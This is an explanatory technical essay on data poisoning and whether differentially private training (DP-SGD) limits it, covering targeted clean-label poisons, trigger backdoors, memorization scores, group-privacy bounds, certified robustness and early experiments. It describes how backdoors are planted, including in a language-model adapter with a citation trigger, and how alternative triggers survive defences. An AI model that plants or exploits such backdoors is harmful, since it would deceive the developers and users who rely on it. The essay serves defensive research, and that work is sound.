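# Differentially private training as a test of whether poisoned data is memorized

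## What is the difference between learning a poison as an exception and as a rule?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. A neural network that classifies pictures starts with arbitrary internal settings, which a training algorithm adjusts step by step until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of example pictures, called the training set. Anyone who can add pictures to the training set can therefore influence the finished network. This may not be hard, because developers gather much of their data from the open web. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which organizations feared poisoning more than any other attack on their machine-learning systems.

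A network can store a planted example as an isolated exception to everything else it has learned, or it can learn a general rule from many planted examples that share a pattern. The two can look alike from outside because both produce the behavior the attacker wants. Differentially private training, a family of methods that limit how much any one training example can change a model, may help tell them apart because it should weaken an exception far more than a rule learned from hundreds of examples. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments between 2019 and 2024 on models that are small by current standards, and the results are mixed.

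### What poisoners try to do

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal.

Indiscriminate poisoning, also called availability poisoning, makes the model worse at everything. The crudest method is to add mislabeled examples, and it may take a great many. Goldblum and colleagues describe a subtler method, which alters every picture in a dataset so that a network trained on the altered pictures does badly on ordinary ones. A social-media company might publish its users' photographs in this form to stop competitors from training on them. Developers usually notice indiscriminate poisoning because accuracy falls.

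A targeted poison changes the model's prediction on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose an attacker wants one particular photograph of an aeroplane to come out as "frog". In the method of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker starts from an ordinary frog picture $x_b$ and searches for a poison picture $x_p$ that solves

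$$x_p = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x - x_b\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x_t$ is the aeroplane photograph and $f(x)$ is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a picture internally, called its features. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the aeroplane's, and the second, with weight $\beta$, keeps the poison looking like the frog. A human labeller therefore correctly labels it "frog". Training on that picture then teaches the network to classify the surrounding region of feature space, including the aeroplane, as frog. One such picture was enough when the developer took a network someone else had trained and adapted it to a new task (transfer learning). Against a network trained from scratch, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50, and they also blended a faint image of the target into each one.

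A trigger backdoor is the third kind. The attacker plants training examples that share a pattern, the trigger, and afterwards any input that carries the trigger gets the attacker's label. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, added copies of traffic-sign pictures with a small yellow square on the stop signs and the label "speed limit". They then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network called it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They took the note off again afterwards.)

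*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) gives the usual definitions of the two measures of how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs that receive the attacker's label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test data with no trigger, and a careful attacker wants it unchanged because developers check it before accepting a model. The yellow square caused the poisoned network to classify 90.3 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average clean accuracy was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent in an unpoisoned network. A targeted poison either succeeds or fails on its one chosen picture, so experimenters repeat the attack on many targets and report the share of successes.

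Attack success rates need a baseline because some errors on triggered pictures would occur without a backdoor. In one of Gu and colleagues' comparisons, the sticker lowered an unpoisoned network's average accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 percent, presumably because it covers part of the sign.

### A score for memorization

Researchers use "memorization" loosely. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, collect several competing definitions for language models alone, from word-for-word reproduction of training text to near-paraphrase, and they list the line between memorization and useful generalization as an open question. For the poisoning debate one definition matters most, because it connects directly to differential privacy. It comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, and it compares training with and without a single example:

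$$\operatorname{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i).$$

Here $i$ is one training example, a picture with its label. $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the probability that a network trained on the whole training set gives the picture that label. $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the same probability when the same algorithm trains the network without this example. The formula uses probabilities over many runs because training involves chance (the starting settings, the order of the examples).

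Suppose a clear photograph of a spaniel is mislabeled "truck". If 1 of 100 networks trained without the photograph calls it a truck, and 97 of 100 trained with it do, its memorization score is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96. A correctly labeled spaniel in a training set with thousands of other dogs might score only 0.01, because 98 of 100 networks trained without it classify it correctly, compared with 99 of 100 trained with it. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

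Moving one term across the equation makes the score more useful here:

$$P_{\text{with}}(i) = P_{\text{without}}(i) + \operatorname{mem}(i).$$

A network may reproduce a training label because it could have predicted the label from the other examples, which is the first term on the right, or because it saw that very example, which is the second. The network has learned the example as an exception when the second term dominates, as with the spaniel labeled "truck". When the first term dominates, the rest of the training set already supports the label, as it does when the network has learned a rule that covers the example.

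Computing the score exactly is impractical for a large dataset because each example would need its own set of training runs, which comes to millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead estimated it by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70 percent of the data, and comparing, for each picture, the networks trained with it and those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32 percent of the pictures scored 0.3 or higher. These were a mixture of mislabelled pictures, outliers, and unusual but legitimate ones, so memorization in this sense is a normal part of training. Feldman and Zhang also found that some of it improves accuracy on rare kinds of picture.

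The score can be near zero for every poisoned picture in a backdoor. Suppose a training set contains 500 pictures of stop signs, each with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". A network retrained without one of them still learns from the other 499 to answer "speed limit" when a yellow square appears, so it almost always gives that answer for the missing picture too. That picture's score is therefore near zero. The same is true of the other 499, although removing all 500 would remove the backdoor completely. Feldman and Zhang's random subsets would not change this, because the average subset would still contain about 350 of the triggered pictures.

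Low scores alone do not show that the network has learned a rule. The score measures whether an example is replaceable, so if the attacker had planted 500 identical copies of the mislabelled spaniel, every copy would also score near zero, even though the network might have learned nothing beyond that one photograph. To find out whether the network has learned something general, an experimenter has to test it on pictures it has never seen. A backdoor's attack success rate measures this when the test pictures are new.

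Whether a poison is targeted depends on what the attacker wants, not on how the network learns it, so a targeted poison need not be an exception, although with very few poisons it nearly always will be. The poisoned frog looks correctly labelled to a person, but its features are close to the aeroplane's, so a network that had never seen it would probably call it an aeroplane. By the score's standard, that makes it an exception. The attacker, though, cares about the effect on another picture, which Feldman and Zhang measure with an influence score. This is the same difference between training with and without example $i$, measured at a test picture instead of at the example itself. When a single poison controls the prediction, its influence on the aeroplane is close to 1. When 50 poisons control it together, removing one may hardly matter, and each influence can be small.

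### Two accounts of how a backdoor gets in

On the exception account, a backdoor is a by-product of a network's spare capacity. Modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, and Feldman describes an experiment in which a standard algorithm fitted over 90 percent of ImageNet with completely random labels. A network that can memorize a million arbitrary labels can also memorize a few hundred poisons without losing clean accuracy. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalizes this idea with a quantity called memorization capacity, which measures how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors.

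Feldman's theory may explain how a network that memorizes poisoned stop signs as exceptions could also mislabel a triggered stop sign it never saw in training, although he built the theory for ordinary rare examples. He treats each class as a mixture of small subpopulations, such as one species of bird seen from one angle, and assumes that the label a network stores for one member carries over to the others. Triggered stop signs could form such a subpopulation, and a new one would then get the label of the stored ones it resembles.

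If a network learns a poison as a rule, it learns the trigger the way it learns any useful feature. In the poisoned training set, a yellow square on a stop sign does predict the label "speed limit", and the training algorithm cannot detect that an attacker created this pattern. NIST's taxonomy similarly reports that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data.

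Some of the direct evidence favours the view that a poison is learned as a rule. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of a poisoned handwritten-digit classifier that appeared to do nothing except recognize the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in one of its later layers were active only when the trigger was present. A network that had learned a rule would be expected to have a single shared detector like this. Such a detector is harder to explain if the network stored hundreds of pictures separately, though a subpopulation of pictures linked by their trigger might produce something similar.

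How fast a network learns poisons is also relevant to whether it learns them as exceptions or as a rule. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, reports that networks usually learn triggered examples faster than clean ones. It attributes this to the triggered examples all pulling the network towards the same label, which pushes its settings in much the same direction, whereas clean examples pull towards many different labels. With the BadNets attack, however, the network sometimes learned the triggered examples more slowly than the clean ones, and the attack still reached a high success rate.

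If backdoors are rules, the next question is how broad they are. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests this on a language model with a planted backdoor, whose trigger was an eight-token citation of section 3.2 of RFC 8472, an internet standards document. The test used 42 openings, including the trigger itself as a control and variants with different RFC numbers, different section numbers, changed capitals and spacing, or a section number with no standard attached. The experimenters expected a broad rule, roughly that any technical authority followed by a numbered section yields the answer "benign", but the results supported a narrower one. Backdoors in image networks can be broad. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) finds that several distinct pixel patterns lead into the same region of feature space, and that these alternative triggers still work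 after state-of-the-art defences have neutralized the original. According to *Lilith* (2026), it is still unclear how a trigger absent from training can set off the same decision.

Some of the disagreement is over the word "memorization". *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) describes backdoors in language models as element-wise memorization, in which the model retains a word or phrase that recurs across many examples, rather than sample-wise memorization, in which it retains a whole training example. A recurring element that determines the label wherever it appears is a very literal rule, so calling backdoors memorization in this sense does not mean they are learned as exceptions.

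Both accounts can also be right, for different numbers of poisons. If only one training picture has the trigger, no other picture supports its label, so the network can fit it only as an exception. If 500 do, the network can learn a rule, because each label can be predicted from the other 499. The switch from exception to rule happens somewhere in between, presumably at a number that depends on how conspicuous the trigger is.

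### What a cap on single examples would do

Suppose a training algorithm could guarantee that no single example changes the finished network by more than a small amount. The exception account predicts that poisons would then fail. Only one picture supports the label "truck" on the spaniel, and the cap limits that picture's effect, so a targeted attack with one poison should succeed about as often as no attack. If the network stores its 500 triggered pictures separately, the cap should keep it from storing any of them, so the backdoor should fail too. Planting more pictures should not help the attacker much. The network would also learn unusual but legitimate examples less well, since the cap applies to every example.

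If the network learns the backdoor as a rule, the backdoor should instead survive a cap on each example's gradient. Each of the 500 triggered pictures pushes the network slightly in roughly the same direction, so the pushes still add up after the cap shrinks them. At a fixed cap, the backdoor's success rate should rise as the attacker plants more pictures. A cap tight enough to erase the backdoor should also erase legitimate patterns that rest on about 500 examples, so clean accuracy should fall as well.

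An experimenter can check this by holding the cap fixed, varying the number of poisons and measuring both rates. A backdoor that survives a tight cap almost certainly relied on the combined effect of many poisons, but one that fails may have been either a set of exceptions or a rule too weak to be learned under the cap. *BackdoorBench* notes that when only 0.1 percent of the examples carry a trigger, their combined push is too weak to dominate training even without a cap.

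### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the precise form of such a cap. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state it for training algorithms. An algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all training sets $D$ and $\tilde{D}$ that differ in one item, and for every set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in \mathcal{S}] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon} \, \Pr[\mathcal{M}(\tilde{D}) \in \mathcal{S}] + \delta .$$

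In words, adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, give or take $\delta$. A smaller epsilon gives a stronger guarantee. At $\epsilon = 0$ (and $\delta = 0$) the example has no effect; at $\epsilon = 1$ it can multiply a probability by up to about 2.7, and at $\epsilon = 8$ by up to about 3,000. Delta is a small allowance for cases in which the factor fails to hold, and experimenters set it very low, at one in a billion in one early study. The guarantee requires a training algorithm that involves chance. The usual one, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's contribution and adds random noise.

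The inequality caps the memorization score. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all networks that call the mislabelled spaniel a truck. Without that picture in the training set, 1 percent of runs produce such a network. When the picture is included, with $\epsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, at most 2.7 percent of runs can do so. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.017, compared with 0.96 in the earlier example. At $\epsilon = 3$ the limit is about 20 percent of runs, and at $\epsilon = 8$ the calculated limit is above 100 percent, which rules nothing out. Feldman gives a general bound of $e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta$ on the score of any example.

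The cap makes almost no difference for the correctly labelled spaniel, because networks that never saw the picture label it correctly anyway. The guarantee also doesn't rule out the 500-picture backdoor. It compares a training set that has all 500 triggered pictures with one that has 499, and a network trained on either may carry the full backdoor without violating the guarantee. The guarantee for the whole group loosens exponentially as the group grows.

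Computer scientists designed differential privacy to protect people whose records are in a dataset. If one record barely affects the output, nobody can learn much about that record from the output. Attacks on trained models linked this idea to memorization, because someone who examines a model can sometimes work out whether a given record was in its training set, and this is easier if the model has memorized the record. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained language models with DP-SGD to test the guarantee in practice. It reported that DP-SGD removed the memorization effect entirely, but the best private model had 10 percent higher test loss (a measure of prediction error), and training was 10 to 100 times slower. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) states that differential privacy provably prevents label memorization, in Feldman's sense, on any dataset.

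That last property made the tool attractive against poisoners, who choose their examples to be as harmful as possible. Ma and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2019. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the algorithm, but not the random noise the algorithm will draw. The inequality still limits what this attacker can achieve by altering a few items, though the protection weakens as more items are altered. NIST's taxonomy now lists differential privacy as a defence against targeted poisoning that follows directly from the definition, with a warning about lost accuracy. The taxonomy does not list it among the defences against backdoors planted through training data.

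## How does private training limit one example, and why does the limit fade for a group?

Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one example can change a network. For each example, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list with one number for every adjustable setting (parameter) of the network. The gradient points in the direction in which the network's error on that example would grow fastest, so the algorithm moves the parameters the opposite way, and a longer gradient moves them further. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a little way against the average, and repeats this thousands of times. A picture of a spaniel labelled "truck" tends to have a much longer gradient than the correctly labelled pictures in its batch, because the network gets it badly wrong, so it can dominate the average.

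### DP-SGD, step by step

DP-SGD changes what happens inside each of those steps. The version that later poisoning experiments mostly build on comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, who also considered a simpler plan: train as usual and add noise only to the finished network. They rejected it because nobody has a tight estimate of how much a neural network's final parameters depend on one example, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. They limit each example's effect during training instead. One step goes like this:

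1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the $N$ training examples enters it independently with probability $q$, the sampling rate, so the batch holds about $qN$ examples.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$, the clipping norm: $\bar g_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|_2 / C)$. If $C = 1$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is. Clipping never changes a gradient's direction.
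4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by $qN$ and move the parameters against the result, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ sets.

In one line, with $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{qN}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

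Private training must clip each example's gradient before summing the gradients, so that adding or removing one example moves the sum by at most $C$. The noise is proportional to $C$, so it is large enough to blur a shift of that size. Many developers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy and can usually do so after averaging, but by then one enormous gradient may already have set the direction of the average.

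The last job is to work out what the whole run guarantees. At any one step, an observer who saw the noisy sum could compare how likely that sum is with a given example in the training set and how likely it is without. The logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss for that step. An example that isn't in the batch causes no loss, which is why random sampling helps, and the losses from different steps partly cancel, so their total grows more slowly than the number of steps. Abadi and colleagues track the total with a procedure they call the moments accountant. Their theorem implies that, for $T$ steps and a small enough epsilon, the guarantee scales roughly as

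$$\epsilon \approx c \, \frac{q \sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Doubling the noise multiplier halves epsilon, and training four times as long doubles it. The clipping norm drops out altogether, because the noise grows and shrinks with it.

Abadi and colleagues consider an example with a sampling rate of 0.01, a noise multiplier of 4, 10,000 steps and a delta of 0.00001. Their accountant gives an epsilon of about 1.26, whereas the best earlier method would have given 9.34 for the same training run. Epsilon is a proven upper limit, so a better proof can lower it without changing the network.

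### The cap on one example

Differential privacy limits the memorization score, the gap between $P_{\text{with}}$ and $P_{\text{without}}$, from two sides. Take $\delta = 0$ for simplicity, which is called pure differential privacy. For the set of networks that give the example its label, the guarantee yields

$$P_{\text{with}} \le e^{\epsilon} P_{\text{without}} .$$

It also works with the two training sets swapped, and for the set of networks that do *not* give the label:

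$$1 - P_{\text{without}} \le e^{\epsilon} (1 - P_{\text{with}}).$$

When the label is very unlikely without the example, the first inequality is the stricter one. When the label is already likely, the second takes over. The gap between the two probabilities can be widest where both inequalities hold with equality. Solving them together gives $P_{\text{without}} = 1/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$ and $P_{\text{with}} = e^{\epsilon}/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, so that

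$$\operatorname{mem}(i) \le \frac{e^{\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}.$$

A positive delta adds $2\delta/(e^{\epsilon}+1)$, which is negligible at the usual values.

| Epsilon | Largest possible memorization score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

The cap is tighter than Feldman's bound of $e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta$, which already exceeds the maximum score of 1 at an epsilon of 0.7. At epsilon 1, a score of 0.46 requires an example whose label was already uncertain, one that 27 percent of networks would predict without training on the example and 73 percent would predict after training on it. For a real exception such as the mislabelled spaniel, the first inequality sets a much lower limit, the 0.017 already calculated.

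With Feldman's threshold of 0.5, the guarantee rules out memorization only when epsilon is below about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). At epsilon 8 it rules out almost nothing, so if a network trained at that setting fails to learn the spaniel's false label, the guarantee does not explain the failure.

Abadi and colleagues point out that the limit on one example holds even if an adversary controls all the rest of the training data. This helps a defender against poisoning, because 499 other poisons cannot loosen the limit on the 500th. But the limit applies to each poison separately, not to all 500 together.

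### Several poisons at once

Suppose an attacker adds $k$ poisons, and let $s_0$ be the probability that the attack "succeeds" on a network trained without any of them, by ordinary error. Add the poisons one at a time. Each addition can multiply the success probability by at most $e^{\epsilon}$ and then add at most $\delta$. After $k$ additions the limit is

$$s_k \le e^{k\epsilon} s_0 + \frac{e^{k\epsilon} - 1}{e^{\epsilon} - 1}\,\delta .$$

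This is group privacy. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) identifies it as the property that yields guarantees against attacks with more than one poison. Because the number of poisons sits in the exponent, the protection goes quickly. Take an epsilon of 1, a delta of 0.00001, and a target picture that 1 in 1,000 clean networks would mislabel in the attacker's favour anyway:

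| Poisons added | Highest attack success rate the guarantee permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.41 |
| 7 | above 1 |

A success rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous at seven poisons. The second inequality still rules out a success rate above 99.9 percent, but that limit has no practical value. The bound becomes vacuous at about 70 poisons when epsilon is 0.1, and at the first poison when epsilon is 8. Under this definition, altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the poison counts in the table would halve for an attacker who edits data already in the set.

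Ma and colleagues proved the same kind of limit in 2019 in a form that covers any goal an attacker might have. They give the attacker a cost function, a number for each possible trained model that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. It could be the distance between the model's parameters and some target parameters, or its error on a set of examples with labels the attacker chose. What matters is the expected cost $J$, the average over the random noise. If $D$ is the clean training set and $\tilde D$ differs from it in at most $k$ items, then for a cost that is never negative, under pure differential privacy,

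$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-k\epsilon} J(D).$$

The proof uses only the definition of differential privacy. For any level $a$, the probability that the cost exceeds $a$ on the clean data is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the same probability after one item has changed. The expected cost is the integral of these probabilities over all levels, so the same bound holds for it, and after $k$ changes the factor becomes $e^{k\epsilon}$. To divide the expected cost by $\tau$, an attacker must therefore change at least $\frac{1}{\epsilon}\log \tau$ items. Cutting the cost to a hundredth takes at least 5 changes at epsilon 1 and at least 47 at epsilon 0.1.

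The second half of the theorem covers costs that are never positive, which can fall at most to $e^{k\epsilon}$ times their clean value. If the attacker scores −1 for each success and 0 otherwise, this half gives the cap on attack success in the table, apart from the delta term. The two halves give very different bounds for the same single-poison attack at epsilon 1. Scoring each failure as a loss of 1 shows only that the attack must fail at least 37 percent of the time, while scoring each success as −1 shows that it must fail more than 99 percent of the time. The guarantee is weaker when delta is above zero, since Ma and colleagues find that a finite number of changes might then be enough to drive the cost to zero.

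### What the first attacks on private learners achieved

Ma and colleagues also wrote attacks, which they believed were the first against private learners. Their attacker picks $k$ training items and adjusts their features by gradient descent to lower the expected cost. They attacked two simple statistical models, logistic regression and ridge regression, rather than DP-SGD or neural networks. The models were made private either by adding noise to the training objective or by adding it to the finished model, a method that doesn't work for large networks.

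Ma and colleagues tested attacks on an artificial dataset of 317 points, with an epsilon of 0.1. The attacks had three goals, which were to raise the model's error on a chosen evaluation set, to pull its predictions there towards chosen labels, and to pull its parameters towards chosen values. Each attack was measured by a cost, where lower is better for the attacker. Changing 10 points brought the costs for the three goals to −0.60, 0.49 and 3.43, and changing all 317 brought them to −1.79, 0.32 and 1.20. Ma and colleagues conclude that ten points were too few to reduce the cost much. The cost kept falling as they increased the number of changed points from 20 to 100.

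They also used real data. They chose a cluster of ten similar patients with an abnormal spine from the records of 310 orthopaedic patients, and tried to make the model classify all ten as normal. The attack brought the cost below 0.69, where the model favors neither class, against both kinds of private learner. In a dataset of 1,598 red wines, with an epsilon of 1, they tried to make the model predict that one of the worst wines was excellent. Changing the data for 100 wines (about 6.3 percent) reduced the cost effectively.

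With 100 changes at epsilon 1, the theorem allows the cost to fall to $e^{-100}$ of its clean value, which is effectively zero, but the attack came nowhere near that. Ma and colleagues found a gap of this kind in all their experiments, and it narrowed as they raised epsilon from 0.1 to 0.5 with the number of changes fixed at 100. In the published version of the paper, they remark that differential privacy seems a substantially stronger defence in practice than in theory. They offer two possible explanations without choosing between them. The gap may arise because the theorem uses only the definition of differential privacy and ignores everything else about how the victim learns, or because their attack was not very good. I would take the second explanation seriously, because a first attempt at a new kind of attack is seldom the best one.

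A vacuous bound predicts neither that an attack will work nor that it will fail, because the guarantee is for the worst case, meaning the worst attacker and the worst possible training set. If 500 triggered pictures fail to plant a backdoor in a network trained at epsilon 1, group privacy does not explain the failure. To find out whether an attack works, researchers had to run it on DP-SGD, the private training algorithm people use for neural networks. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) recounts how later work after Ma and colleagues took up DP-SGD for this reason.

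### Pushing in the same direction

Under group privacy, the proven limit is weaker for a group of examples than for one. The noise may also hide a group less well in practice, because clipped gradients that point in the same direction still add up. A rough calculation shows how much less.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples, the sampling rate is 0.01, the noise multiplier is 1 and training takes 5,000 steps. Consider one poison whose gradient always has the full length $C$ and always points the same way. It enters about 50 of the 5,000 batches, so over the whole run it contributes a push of $50C$ in its chosen direction. The noise acts in that direction too, with standard deviation $C$ at each step. But the noise is as likely to push forwards as backwards, and independent pushes accumulate with the square root of their number, so the total noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5{,}000}\,C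 \approx 71C$. The poison's push therefore comes to about 0.7 of the accumulated noise. For $k$ poisons that all push the same way, the ratio is

$$\frac{k \, q \, T \, C}{\sigma C \sqrt{T}} = \frac{k \, q \sqrt{T}}{\sigma},$$

and 500 of them reach about 350 times the noise.

The same quantity, $q\sqrt{T}/\sigma$, appears in the formula for epsilon that Abadi and colleagues derived. This ratio is small when a network has a strong guarantee for one example, and it is $k$ times as large for a group of $k$ examples.

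To see what a ratio of 0.7 means, suppose the network classifies the spaniel as a truck once its parameters have moved $25C$ in the spaniel's direction. Noise alone would move them that far in about 36 percent of runs, and training on the spaniel would raise that to about 64 percent, a real but unreliable effect. With 500 aligned poisons, the parameters would move about $25{,}000C$, and noise of $71C$ could not keep them below the threshold in any run.

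A group's effect also depends on whether its examples share a rule or are unrelated exceptions, because this determines whether their gradients add up. If the attacker plants 500 mislabelled pictures that have nothing in common, their gradients point in many unrelated directions. In the direction that matters for any one picture, only that picture's gradient contributes, so each stays at a ratio of about 0.7. The gradients of the 500 triggered stop signs point the same way, so their combined ratio can reach 350, even though each example faces the same limit.

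These ratios are upper estimates because they assume that every poison contributes at full strength for the whole run and ignore the opposing effect of clean examples. An example's gradient shrinks once the network has learned it. Thousands of correctly labelled stop signs counteract any update that would turn stop signs in general into speed-limit signs, but they counteract a rule about the yellow square much less, because none of them has one. A ratio of 350 could fall a great deal and the signal would still far exceed the noise, whereas a ratio of 0.7 is small even before any reduction. With about 14 aligned poisons the ratio is 10, and it is hard to tell from arithmetic alone whether the signal would still exceed the noise.

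### Certificates tighter than group privacy

A certificate is a proof that no attacker who changes at most $k$ training examples could have altered a particular prediction. The usual method is to train many private networks on the same data, each with fresh noise, and let them vote. Suppose 99 percent of them classify a picture as a frog. The privacy guarantee limits how far the vote shares can move when $k$ examples change, and if "frog" is still ahead in the worst case, the prediction has a certificate. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2022) derives such certificates directly from group privacy for federated learning, in which many participants train one model together.

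Applying the guarantee one poison at a time gives a much looser bound than necessary, because a single pair of epsilon and delta describes a training run only coarsely and the bound loosens further with each poison. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, analyse all $k$ poisons together. The number of poisons in a batch follows a binomial distribution. With five poisons and a sampling rate of 0.01, about 95 percent of batches contain none, 4.8 percent contain one and only 0.1 percent contain two. The noise therefore has to hide a shift of one clipping norm in about one batch in twenty, and larger shifts very rarely. Saxena and colleagues combine the training steps numerically, using the privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid delta for every epsilon. For attackers who add or remove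 examples, the result is tight in a black-box sense: no proof can do better if it relies only on the algorithm's settings and treats the network and the data as unknown.

Saxena and colleagues also report an error in a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which had improved on group privacy for DP-SGD. They say it didn't account for how a larger group can shift the sum further. If they are right, the certificates based on that analysis overstated the proven protection. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version and report that their own method still certifies more than it does.

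They take an image network pretrained on ImageNet and train it for eight passes over CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten classes), with a noise multiplier of 3 and batches of 128. They observe that at such settings each noisy step behaves much like plain Gaussian noise with an effective standard deviation of $\sigma/q$, which gives the same signal-to-noise estimate as before. By that approximation, one example can push the result by at most about 0.048 standard deviations of the accumulated noise. A vote of 99 to 1 would then hold until the combined push reaches about 2.3 standard deviations, which takes just under 50 changed examples, or 0.1% of the training set. Group privacy at a delta of 0.00001 would guarantee this only up to roughly half that number.

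Such a certificate covers a picture only if it is unaltered, which is enough against a targeted poison. In a backdoor attack, the attacker also adds a trigger to the test picture, so the certificate has to allow for that change. Saxena and colleagues do this by adding noise to the test picture. Their proof covers any trigger that alters the picture by less than a fixed total amount, which excludes large, conspicuous triggers.

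The newest framework, in Rose and Oprea's *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), randomizes the data instead of the gradients, so it doesn't use private training. Each voting network trains on a random sample of the examples, with noise added to the pictures and labels, and the test picture gets noise too. The attacker can replace examples but not insert or delete them, and there are separate limits on the number of corrupted examples and on the size of the changes to each picture, each label and the test input. Several earlier certificates are special cases of this framework. A defender who can assume the attacker makes only small changes to each picture may be able to tolerate more corrupted pictures. DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't allow this trade because it has to hold for the worst possible change to each example.

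Better accounting will not give a useful guarantee against 500 poisons in 50,000 examples. At the settings Saxena and colleagues used, 500 examples pushing in the same direction could shift the network by about 24 times the noise, and their certificate is already as tight as the algorithm's settings allow. A useful limit on a group that large would need facts about the particular data or network, such as how strongly the clean pictures counteract the poisons.

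## Does private training stop poisons that carry no trigger?

Ma and colleagues had attacked only simple statistical models. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested DP-SGD against an established attack on both a simple model and neural networks. They had found that poisoned gradients tend to be longer than clean ones and to point in other directions, and they proposed that a defence should shrink both differences, whatever the attack, an approach they called gradient shaping. DP-SGD was a convenient way to try this because clipping limits gradient length and noise blurs direction. They weren't trying to provide privacy and never calculated an epsilon, and many of their settings, including every one with clipping and no noise, give no useful privacy guarantee.

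### One poison

Hong and colleagues used the frog-and-aeroplane attack of Shafahi and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the network and all its parameters. They chose 100 test examples from one class as targets. For each target, the attacker tried to make a poison from each of 100 examples of another class that the network already represented in a similar way. The network trained on clean data for 100 passes, then for 50 more with a poison mixed in. The attack counted as a success if any one candidate made the network misclassify the target at any point in those 50 passes without lowering overall accuracy by more than about 5 percent.

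These rules favor the attacker, who gets up to 100 attempts per target and counts as successful even if the target flips only briefly. An attacker with one attempt against one finished model would probably do worse.

Hong and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records from Purchase-100, which sorts shopping records into 100 styles of customer. They trained a small fully connected network on FashionMNIST, which has 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, which was very small even by 2020 standards.

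They measured the cost of the defence as relative accuracy drop (RAD), the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

$$\text{RAD} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of an ordinary model trained on clean data. A fall from 60 to 54 percent is a RAD of 0.1.

On Purchase-100, the attack succeeded on 46.58 percent of targets under ordinary training. A clipping norm of 0.1 without noise cut this to 9.33 percent, with a RAD below 0.1. On FashionMNIST, a clipping norm of 1 reduced the success rate to 1.33 percent with a RAD of 0.04, and a norm of 2 with a noise multiplier of 0.8 stopped every attack. On CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 reduced success from 50 to 21 percent, but the RAD was 0.48, so the network lost almost half its accuracy. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, the success rate was about the same, 21.21 percent, but the RAD was only 0.15.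 Noise normally reduces accuracy, and Hong and colleagues don't explain why it seemed to help here.

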